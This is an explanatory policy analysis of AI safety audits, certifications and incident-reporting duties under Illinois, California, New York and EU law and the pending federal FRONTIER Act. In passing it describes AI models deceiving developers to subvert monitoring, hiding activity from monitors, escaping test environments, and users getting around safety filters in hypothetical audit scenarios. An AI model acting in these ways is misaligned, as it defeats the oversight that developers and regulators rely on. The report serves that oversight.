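# Reporting Failed AI Safety Audits to Regulators and Police: Triggers, Evidence Thresholds and the Costs of Error

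## AI safety audits and the reports developers already owe

In an AI safety audit, an outside body examines how a company that builds advanced AI systems guards against serious harm. The auditor may look at the systems, the safeguards around them and how the company decides what to release. Such audits have so far been voluntary in the United States, but from 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo one every year.

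An auditor who finds a developer's safeguards inadequate has information that a regulator, or in an extreme case the police, may need quickly. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all written duties to report AI incidents, most with deadlines counted in days, but they have written far less about bad audit results.

### The companies concerned

In US state law, a frontier developer is a company that trains a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model whose training, including later fine-tuning, takes more than 10^26 computing operations. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* put the number of such models at a handful in July 2026 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The heavier duties, including audits, apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue together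 with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. In practice, the three state laws cover any major developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer has its head office.

These laws also address a narrow range of harm. They focus on catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes, for example, a chatbot giving one patient bad medical advice.

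### Tests, audits and certificates

Before releasing a model, a developer's own staff typically test whether it can help someone build a weapon, whether users can talk it out of its refusals, and whether it tries to get around monitoring. The developer chooses the tests and decides what result is good enough. Outside evaluators often take part, but on terms the developer sets.

California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how the company identifies and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must also describe how the company uses third parties to check its work. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws, distinguishes this policy commitment, which the company describes for itself, from a mandate to undergo an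 audit.

In an audit, an outside body compares what the company does with a stated standard and reports where the two differ. The audit therefore covers records, internal controls and the powers of the staff in charge, as well as the behaviour of models. The law firm Cooley reads the Illinois law as a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk towards asking them to demonstrate that the processes work. Its lawyers also say that such an audit differs from familiar financial and privacy audits because somebody has to substantiate judgements about whether a model is safe and whether a mitigation is effective. An accountant can check a balance against a bank statement, but there is no equivalent document for checking the claim that a safeguard will hold against a determined user.

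A certificate is a formal statement by an outside body that a system or organisation meets a standard. Customers and regulators can rely on it, and the issuer can refuse or withdraw it. An audit may lead to a certificate, but the Illinois audit does not. The lead auditor there must sign the report "certifying the results of the audit", which vouches only for the findings, so a report that lists a dozen failures would satisfy the rule. European law comes closer to certification in this sense. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment before they sell them, and an assessment by an independent assessor leads to a certificate. High-risk systems are, broadly, those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing, or as safety components in regulated products. For most of the sensitive uses, the provider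 may do the assessment itself.

### The Illinois audit law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It is the first US state law to require third-party audits of AI developers. The bill met almost no opposition in the legislature, and OpenAI endorsed it. The audit rule applies from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, so only the text can be assessed for now.

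The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects these conditions to considerably reduce the number of eligible auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the necessary independence.

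The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking and copying.

What the auditor examines is compliance with one section of the Act, the section on the safety framework. The developer must write a framework, publish it and follow it. The document has to describe, among other things:

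- the thresholds at which the company considers a model's capabilities dangerous, and how it measures them;
- the mitigations it applies, and how it reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- its protection of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, against theft or tampering;
- its procedures for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
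- its handling of risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The developer largely sets the standard it is audited against, because it defines the thresholds and selects the mitigations. An auditor can therefore find full compliance with a weak framework, so a clean report is some evidence of discipline but weaker evidence of safety. The mandatory audit also does not cover the duty to report incidents to the state, which is in a different section of the Act. The auditor will check that the company has described a way of handling incidents and follows it, but has no mandate to check whether the state received every report it should have.

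The auditor must write a report that states whether the developer has substantially complied, describes and explains any material deviations, and recommends improvements. The report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior people are in charge of implementation and have real authority. It must also name the personnel involved, disclose conflicts of interest, and describe the method and the information reviewed.

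The auditor gives this report to the developer, and the Act does not require the auditor to send any of it to the state. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (a single agency). The developer makes the redactions and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the justification for it as far as those concerns permit. It keeps the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

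DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. Officials may request access to the report, but the access they get is "with redactions". However, the Act exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit report in the possession of the agency or the Attorney General, which would be pointless if they could never hold one. The Illinois General Assembly most likely expected some full copies to reach officials, perhaps through a developer's voluntary disclosure or a lawsuit, and protected those copies without creating a power to demand them. The lack of such a power matters in an emergency, because a developer could properly redact a precise account of how to defeat a safeguard on public-safety grounds, and an official would need that account to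 judge how urgent the problem is.

A large developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same penalties apply to a company that does not follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect these penalties. A bad audit result carries no penalty of its own, but Cooley warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between policy and practice.

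No other state has gone as far. Virginia has enacted SB 384, which according to DLA Piper directs state officials to evaluate the feasibility and impact of a system in which government-licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations, would assess frontier developers. The federal commitment to audits is only voluntary. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming* describes a nonbinding White House accord with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia, which calls for the companies to use independent external audits and have a board committee oversee the resulting reports. Congress has not displaced the state rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts to override state AI laws since December 2025 have been executive measures and proposals,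 none of them a statute, though the pending FRONTIER Act would address both auditing and incident reporting.

### Reports that developers owe after an incident

Duties to report incidents are more developed than duties to undergo audits. The first came in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved that September. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* followed, and Illinois borrowed heavily from both.

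| Law and start date | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53: since 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act: from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315: from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
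| EU AI Act, high-risk systems: 2 August 2026 in the 2024 text, with a postponement proposed | Serious incident | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk: since 2 August 2025 | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

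The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its section on incident reports sets no later date. Cooley give 2028 as the start of the law, but only the framework and audit duties wait until then. As of December 2026, California's is therefore the only one of the three state duties in force. In Europe, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems to no later than December 2027 for the sensitive uses and August 2028 for products. The start date for the high-risk row is the one in the EU AI Act as amended, not the one in the 2024 text.

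The states also differ on when the reporting period starts. In California it starts with the discovery of the incident, according to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal database. In Illinois the 72 hours start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the current text of that state's rule, adds a second starting point, when the developer formally determines that an incident has occurred. All three states set a shorter limit of 24 hours for telling an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

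The three states define "critical safety incident" narrowly, using the same four categories. The first is unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can apply before any harm has occurred, so the theft of a leading model's weights would not be a critical safety incident if the thief had not yet used them.

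The EU's definition of a "serious incident" covers more kinds of harm but doesn't trigger reporting any earlier. The AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The AI Act sets no deadline in days for general-purpose models, but a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets limits of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

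Little is known outside government about how often developers use these channels. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records laws and promise anonymised annual summaries instead. California's summaries are due to begin on 1 January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

### A danger found before any incident

In a hypothetical case from the spring of 2028, an auditor in Illinois discovers that users can get around the safeguard meant to stop a model, already on sale, from helping with a biological weapon. Nobody has yet done so for that purpose. The weights have not been leaked or stolen, and the model has neither escaped control nor deceived its developer. None of the four categories applies, so neither the 72-hour deadline in Illinois and New York nor California's 15-day deadline begins to run.

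The auditor records the finding in the audit report, as a material deviation if the developer has departed from its framework. After receiving the report, the developer has 30 days to send the state a redacted copy, ten times as long as it would have had to report an incident. The redactions may include the description of the weakness. The audit itself takes additional time, and the Act sets no deadline for the auditor's report beyond the yearly cycle.

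Officials receive some information before anything goes wrong. In Illinois and New York, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. But developers write these summaries themselves, on a fixed schedule or at a product launch, and a bad finding does not make them due sooner. The EU goes further for high-risk systems, whose providers must inform the authorities when they become aware that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even if no harm has occurred. That duty does not cover general-purpose models as such, which are what frontier developers train. For those models, neither the three states nor the EU has enacted a reporting duty triggered by an outside auditor's conclusion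 that the safeguards are inadequate.

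## What counts as a failed safety certification

The auditor in the 2028 example found a safeguard that users could get around. Other bad audit results reveal much less about danger, so a duty to report every "failure" would send the authorities a great deal of harmless material. In the broadest sense, a safety certification has failed whenever the outside body cannot state that the developer meets the standard. That includes audits which, like the Illinois one, were never meant to produce a certificate. Six outcomes can leave an auditor in this position:

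- the developer broke its own published safety framework;
- the developer followed its framework, but the framework is inadequate;
- the auditor found a dangerous capability in a model;
- a safeguard did not work;
- the developer denied the auditor the access needed to judge;
- a certifier refused, suspended or withdrew a certificate.

### What each outcome reveals about danger

A breach of the framework is mainly evidence of poor discipline. It is a reason to trust the company's other assurances less, but how dangerous it is depends on which promise the company broke. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives a mock example of how an auditor might score the objective of keeping a model's safety case (the argument that the model is safe enough to use) accurate after release. The auditor marks yes or no for each of five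 controls, including a procedure for escalating incidents and a quarterly review of threats. A company that skipped a quarterly review gets the same "no" as a company with no escalation procedure, although only the missing procedure is likely to matter in an emergency.

If the developer kept its promises but the promises were too weak, the weakness probably affects every model the framework covers. For example, a company might set its danger threshold so high that a model could cause serious harm before reaching it. But a weak framework doesn't mean that any particular model is dangerous. The model may be incapable of serious harm, or staff may take precautions that aren't in the framework.

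Findings about capabilities and safeguards concern the model more directly, but neither kind is enough on its own to show danger. If a model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent when testers switch its safeguards off, the test indicates how bad misuse could be, but not whether a member of the public could get the same help. If a test shows that users can get around a model's refusals, the model may still have no dangerous information to give, or another barrier may stop the attempt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system from one part examined in isolation. Direct evidence of danger requires finding both a dangerous capability and a safeguard failure in the same model, plus some reason to think that no other barrier would hold.

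An auditor who is denied access learns nothing about the model from the denial. The developer may have something to hide, or its security department may be cautious. Some limit on access is normal. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and at the lower levels auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They place the best current practice at the lowest level. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, including the one at which an auditor could rule out significant deception. A restriction should therefore count as a failure only when it stops the auditor from reaching the conclusion the audit was meant to reach.

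A decision about a certificate follows from some other finding, and that finding matters more than the decision. *Understanding the status of your certification*, from the large British certifier BSI, allows refusal when a client does not meet the standard, but also when the client uses BSI's services misleadingly. The standard may also be more demanding than the law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a state bill as it stood in July, describes a "minimum compliance standard" for meeting legal requirements and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceed them. A developer whose product is lawful and fairly safe could still miss the advanced standard. European law nevertheless requires assessors of high-risk AI systems to notify the authorities when they refuse a certificate.

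### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

The Illinois audit is a compliance audit, limited to whether the developer follows the rules on its framework. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the framework and the measures behind it are good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, provides for both, in different wording.

The compliance audit would apply to large frontier developers, which the bill defines as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. As in Illinois, an outside auditor would state each year whether the company has "substantially complied". The bill does not define that phrase, so the auditor would have to decide how many and what kinds of broken promises it allows.

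The adequacy assessment would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. A licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

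This definition makes the result hard to interpret as a measure of danger. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, and on a simple expected-value test the mitigation is acceptable if the expected benefits are larger than that. The bill does not prescribe this calculation, but under any weighing of benefits against risks, a very useful model could pass with a risk that many people would consider far too high, and a nearly useless one could fail with a small risk.

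Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the two checks to grading an essay. A professor can quickly see whether a student answered the question, but has to work much harder to judge whether the argument is sound. Each higher tier carries every duty of the tiers below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors. A very large developer would therefore undergo both checks, and could easily pass one and fail the other.

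Suppose a developer's framework requires it to give every new model a written biology exam and to add safeguards if the model scores above a set mark. If a model scores below the mark and the developer releases it without extra safeguards, a compliance auditor would find nothing wrong. An IVO might still fail the framework because a written exam is a poor guide to whether the model can help a novice with laboratory work. The results could be reversed for a developer that promises outside testers four weeks with each model but gives them two. If its safeguards are strong and the shorter tests were informative, the IVO could find the mitigation acceptable while the compliance auditor reports a material deviation.

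Even within the adequacy assessment, the bill requires the company's follow-up report to the government to separate the IVO's determination on whether the company conforms to its framework from any significant concerns about whether the framework is adequate. An official told only that a developer had "failed" would not know whether the problem was the developer's conformity to its framework or the framework's adequacy.

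Some companies would never undergo an adequacy assessment. King notes that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue, and so fall outside the "very large" category. With revenue below $50 million, it would also avoid the compliance audit. For middle-tier developers, the main protection against a company faithfully following a weak framework is the set of minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would write.

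The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) would apply such a minimum to every covered developer. In its blueprint, federal standards define what is adequate and independent assessors verify that companies comply. An inadequate framework would then itself be a breach, which is easier to prove than a disputed professional judgement. But the government would have to keep its definition of adequacy up to date. Otherwise, a developer could fully comply with an outdated standard.

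### Nonconformities and certificates

Certifiers of management systems have long graded failures by seriousness, and they already do so for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation that develops, provides or uses AI should manage it. A certificate against this standard covers the organisation's policies and processes, not the safety of any particular model. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2025) describes a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which supplements the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 with requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates.

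A nonconformity is an organisation's failure to fulfil a requirement. *Definition of nonconformity*, an answer published by European Accreditation, the association of bodies that supervise European certifiers, quotes the two grades in the general rules. A major nonconformity affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and a minor one does not. Serious doubt about whether a process is under control can make a finding major, as can several minor findings about the same requirement.

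According to Schellman, a certification firm, a company has a minor nonconformity if it sometimes failed to carry out a procedure, and a major one if it has no procedure to address the requirement at all. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a developer that assessed the risks of nine releases out of ten would probably receive a minor finding, while a developer with no process for assessing risks would receive a major one. These grades reflect how well the management system works, not the size of the possible harm, so a minor grade can be misleading where one lapse is enough for a catastrophe. The tenth release might be the only model capable of helping with a weapon. An auditor could still grade that lapse as major if it cast doubt on the whole process.

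The grade determines what must happen before the certifier grants or renews a certificate. For a major nonconformity, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected the problem and dealt with its cause. For a minor one, the certifier need only accept the company's plan to do this and check the result at a later audit. European Accreditation discusses a company whose management review left out two topics required by ISO 9001, the quality-management standard. The certifier graded this as minor because the company's quality department was handling both topics anyway. The company changed its template for the following year's review and received its certificate. RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, objected that the client demonstrably did not meet every requirement when it was certified. The published reply was that the rules allow such a conditional decision, so a company can hold a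 valid certificate while known failures remain uncorrected.

A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate if a problem emerges after issuing it. *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate*, from the Norwegian certifier DNV, defines suspension as time-limited and withdrawal as permanent. Its grounds for starting suspension include an inadequate response to nonconformities, failure to implement a major part of the system, and refusal to allow scheduled audits. Each is a good reason to stop relying on the certificate, but none shows that a dangerous model is in use.

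An earlier US bill used "certification" to mean self-certification. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (S. 3312) would have required companies deploying "critical-impact" AI systems to certify to the Secretary of Commerce that they complied with federal testing standards. A company that found its system noncompliant would have had to notify the Secretary "without undue delay", fix the problem and send a fuller report within 10 days. This duty would have applied to any breach of the standards, whether or not it was dangerous. A Senate committee sent an amended version to the full chamber in December 2024, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended weeks later.

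### Four hard cases

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer has no record of a safety review that its framework requires, although the model appears harmless. The auditor first has to establish whether staff did the review but failed to record it, or never did it. If they did it, the breach is a paperwork failure that the developer can correct, and the auditor may still be able to report substantial compliance. If they never did it, the model's harmlessness is only an assumption, and the auditor needs to test the model or see other evidence before treating the breach as minor.

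A dangerous capability behind working safeguards often does not count as a failure. Developers write safety frameworks because they expect some models to become dangerous, and a company that detects the capability and applies the promised protections has done what it said it would. But this conclusion depends on the safeguards staying as they were during the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They recommend stating the assumptions behind each finding and letting the finding expire when those assumptions no longer hold. The auditor should therefore name the changes that would undo the conclusion, such as publishing the model's weights, which would let others run the model without the developer's filters.

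A developer may also cancel an audit before the auditor has written anything down. There is then no finding, but the auditor cannot state that the developer meets the standard, so this counts as a failed certification in the broad sense. It belongs with denied access because the developer has prevented a judgement, possibly for an innocent reason such as cost or a security dispute. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to describe any material limit on its access in its report, but the bill's section on independent verification has no rule on dismissing an IVO partway through. Auditors should normally let a company correct factual errors before they finalise a report, so the company will often know about a bad finding while the report is still a draft. A cancellation at that stage deserves more suspicion than one before the work began.

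Conflicting audits are harder to resolve, even when the developer hasn't sought out a lenient auditor. When a new auditor passes a developer that an earlier one failed, the developer may have fixed the problem, or the auditors may have examined different versions of the model or had different access. They may also have used different methods, since each applicant for an IVO licence under the FRONTIER Act would propose its own benchmarks and metrics. The later result should replace the earlier one only if the new auditor has addressed the specific finding. If the first auditor has a method that reliably defeats a safeguard, a clean result from an auditor who didn't try that method is weak evidence against the finding. When auditors disagree over whether a framework is adequate, neither can settle the question with a demonstration. The bill would let the government order a further assessment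 to "reproduce or validate" findings.

Certifiers of management systems have a narrower protection. Under a rule from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2017), a company could transfer only a valid certificate to a new certifier, so it could not transfer a suspended one. IAF ceased operations on 1 January 2026 and refers readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation for current information. A transfer rule does not settle a conflict between two separate audits.

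### Which failures are candidates for a report

An outcome may warrant a report if it gives the auditor reason to think catastrophic harm could occur before the ordinary correction process finishes. Homewood and colleagues suggest a similar distinction for companies' own decisions. A developer could name "key areas" in advance, such as the process for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and delay releases if it does not comply in those areas. The same approach would help auditors separate serious breaches from clerical ones.

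| Outcome | Candidate for a report | Ordinary correction |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the framework | The developer skipped or disabled a control against catastrophic misuse or loss of control | Staff did the work but recorded it late or badly |
| Inadequate framework | The developer relies on it for a dangerous model already in use, including inside the company | The weakness affects only models not yet built |
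| Dangerous capability | No effective safeguard protects it | Safeguards hold and the framework provides for the capability |
| Failed safeguard | It protected a dangerous capability and no other barrier is sufficient | The possible harm is limited, or other barriers hold |
| Denied access or a cancelled audit | The auditor cannot rule out a catastrophic risk as a result | The auditor can reach a conclusion by other means |
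| Certificate refused, suspended or withdrawn | The underlying reason is one of those above | The company missed an optional higher standard, or has a lapse that poses no immediate danger |

A report about denied access should state only that the auditor could not complete the work and why. An official can then demand the missing information or order another assessment without treating the denial as a finding that the model is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act sets a much higher bar for its mandatory emergency referral, which is due within 72 hours and applies only when an IVO determines that inadequate mitigation poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

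## The findings that would oblige someone to report

The 72-hour referral is the fastest of several ways a bad finding would reach the government under the FRONTIER Act. The bill also sets deadlines for routine bad results and for good results that no longer hold. No other US proposal or law described so far separates these cases, so the bill is the fullest design available. However, its duties would apply only to IVOs, the licensed assessors of the very largest developers.

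### Where the bill stands

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. *US HB9925* (2026), a page on the legislative tracker LegiScan, lists two more sponsors from each party. The bill went that day to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and to the Science Committee for the parts in its field, and the page lists no later action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a floor vote in December.

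On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill and, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, said the full text would follow. It had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would widen incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The current Congress ends in early January, so a member will probably have to reintroduce the bill in the new House, where Democrats will have the majority. The July text remains the only full version, and its deadlines could change.

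The July text would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. The November outline would instead let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

The July text would bar states from requiring developers to report certain incidents, including "material failure of a safety mitigation," but the bill's own list of reportable incidents leaves that one out. A developer whose safeguard failed would then not owe anyone an incident report, unless the failure also led to an incident on the bill's list. States might still be able to require auditors to report such failures, because the bar covers only obligations on developers, but a court would have to settle that. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the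 forum LessWrong, warns that the bar would remain even if a court struck down the federal transparency sections, because nothing in the July text makes one depend on the other.

### Regular assessment reports

An IVO would decide how often to report based on how severe the developer's risks are and how quickly they change, but it would have to report at least every six months. It would send each report simultaneously to the developer and to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would also license the IVOs. This is a clear improvement on Illinois, where the auditor reports only to the developer and the state waits up to 30 days for a copy the developer has redacted.

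The report would list any failure, deficiency or material weakness the IVO has identified in the company's mitigation of catastrophic risk, together with the corrections needed. The lead assessor would certify that the report omits no material information. The U.S. House bill sets no minimum severity for this list, so officials would receive minor and grave weaknesses in the same report and on the same schedule.

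The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections. The IVO has seven days to reply with a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. The developer must send the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the opinion within 30 days of receiving the original report.

The opinion goes to the developer first. If the developer answers on day 14 and the IVO concludes on day 15 that the plan is hopeless, the Under Secretary may not learn this until day 30. Officials can ask for the unredacted assessment and its supporting materials at any time, and can order an extra assessment to check whether the developer has made the corrections, but they would need a reason to ask.

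The bill also requires the developer to describe a plan without expressly requiring it to carry the plan out. Failing to reply could cost the company up to $1 million a day, but the bill itself sets no penalty for an inadequate plan that is honestly described and submitted on time. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action", so regulations may later create a duty to fix the problem.

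### When a favourable finding no longer holds

Six months is a long time in the life of an AI model, and the bill therefore provides for supplemental reports between the regular ones. An IVO must send one within seven days of determining, in light of new information, emergent capabilities or material changes to a model, that:

- an earlier finding of acceptable mitigation is no longer valid;
- corrections it recommended earlier would no longer be enough;
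- something the developer stated in a post-assessment report is no longer accurate, or is materially misleading.

The last of these would cover a company that promised to fix a weakness by June and had not done so by July. The supplemental report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It must explain what prompted it, recommend any further corrections and assess whether the problem poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The deadlines that follow are shorter than for a regular report. The developer has seven days to reply, the IVO has seven days to give its opinion, and both must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of receipt.

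All three conditions refer back to an earlier document, which leaves a gap. If the last report already found the company's mitigation inadequate, a newly discovered weakness does not overturn a favourable finding. The IVO would have to file a supplemental report only if the discovery made the IVO's recommended corrections insufficient or one of the company's statements untrue. Otherwise the IVO could leave the new weakness for its next regular report, even if the weakness were worse than everything in the last one. The same delay could occur during an IVO's first assessment of a company, when there is no earlier report to correct.

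The seven days start when the IVO "determines" that a condition applies, so an IVO could suspect for weeks that a safeguard had failed without any deadline starting. Some of that time is useful, since a second round of testing may show that the first result was a fluke. But the bill sets no limit on it, even if the IVO is slow because it is cautious or overworked. Developers face a stricter rule for incidents, because their 72 hours start once they know enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

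### One finding, day by day

Suppose an IVO sends the Under Secretary a favourable report on 1 March. On 10 April its testers find a way of wording requests that gets past the filter meant to stop a widely used model from giving expert help with a pathogen. They spend two weeks checking that the method works reliably and that no other barrier would stop a user. On 24 April the IVO determines that its March finding is no longer valid. If everyone then uses all the time allowed, the remaining dates are as follows.

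| Date | Event | What the Under Secretary receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Regular assessment report | A favourable finding |
| 10 April | Testers first get past the filter | Nothing |
| 24 April | IVO determines that the March finding is no longer valid | Nothing |
| 1 May | Supplemental report due | A full account of the weakness, with a view on imminence |
| 8 May | Developer's reply to the IVO due | Nothing |
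| 15 May | IVO's opinion on the reply due | Nothing |
| 22 May | Developer's response to the government due | The developer's plan and the IVO's opinion of it |

The government hears of the weakness three weeks after the testers find it, and learns after six weeks whether the proposed repair is adequate. This timetable does not require the developer to switch off or restrict the model in the meantime. A responsible company would probably repair the filter within days of hearing of the weakness, and the IVO could telephone the company on 10 April. The deadlines matter when a company disputes the finding or delays the repair.

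With small changes to the facts, the same discovery could reach officials within 17 days or after almost five months. If the IVO determines on 24 April that the failure also poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce by 27 April. If the March report had been unfavourable on other grounds, and none of the conditions for a supplemental report applied, the government might not hear about the filter until the next regular report, due by 1 September.

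### Referrals

The IVO must make a referral if it determines both that a model fails to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk and that it fails in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must do so "as soon as practicable" and within 72 hours. In the referral, the IVO asks the Secretary to consider an emergency order suspending or restricting the model, and the Secretary may decline.

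Only an IVO has this duty. A developer with $3 billion in revenue would be too small to need an IVO and would have only the yearly compliance audit. If the compliance auditor found the same broken filter, the bill would not require a warning to anyone in government. The emergency power covers every frontier developer, so the Secretary could halt this company's model but might have no way of knowing there was a reason to. Officials would receive the auditor's report from the developer within 30 days. The bill is inconsistent about redactions. One clause would give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any document that a developer publishes with redactions, while another gives access to the audit report only in redacted form.

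An IVO may, but need not, refer "any violation of this section" to the US Attorney General and to those state attorneys general who have opted in. The section covers only independent verification, so the referral is mainly a remedy for obstruction. It applies to a developer that refuses access, ignores an assessment or misleads the government in its reply. A developer that breaks its own safety framework violates a different section. A developer whose mitigation is inadequate may not be violating anything, because the section requires it to undergo assessments and answer them, but not to pass them. Attorneys general who opt in would still see such findings, because they receive the assessment and supplemental reports.

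### Incidents, and what happens inside tests

The bill would require developers themselves to report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois will from January. Its definition of these incidents is wider than theirs because it includes unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt.

As in the state laws, a model's deception of its developer counts as an incident only "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". The exclusion exists because testers deliberately give models a motive and an opportunity to deceive. If every deception they elicited counted as an incident, the developers who tested hardest would have the worst records. But the exclusion also means that a developer would owe no incident report when a model switches off its monitoring in a test, even though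 the model may well do the same in real use.

Under this wording, the duty to report depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose a developer gives a model programming problems to measure its skill, and the model hides part of its activity from the monitoring system. The exclusion does not apply because the evaluation was not designed to elicit deception, so the developer must report the episode if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the developer had designed the same exercise to see whether the model would hide its activity, it would not have to report the episode under this category.

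The exclusion for tests also covers only deception, not loss of control, so a model that broke out of a test environment and reached outside systems could trigger a report whatever the test was for. But the bill does not define loss of control, and a developer might argue that staff who could have stopped the model at any time never lost control. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, asked for new language on containing AI systems after the summer's intrusion involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

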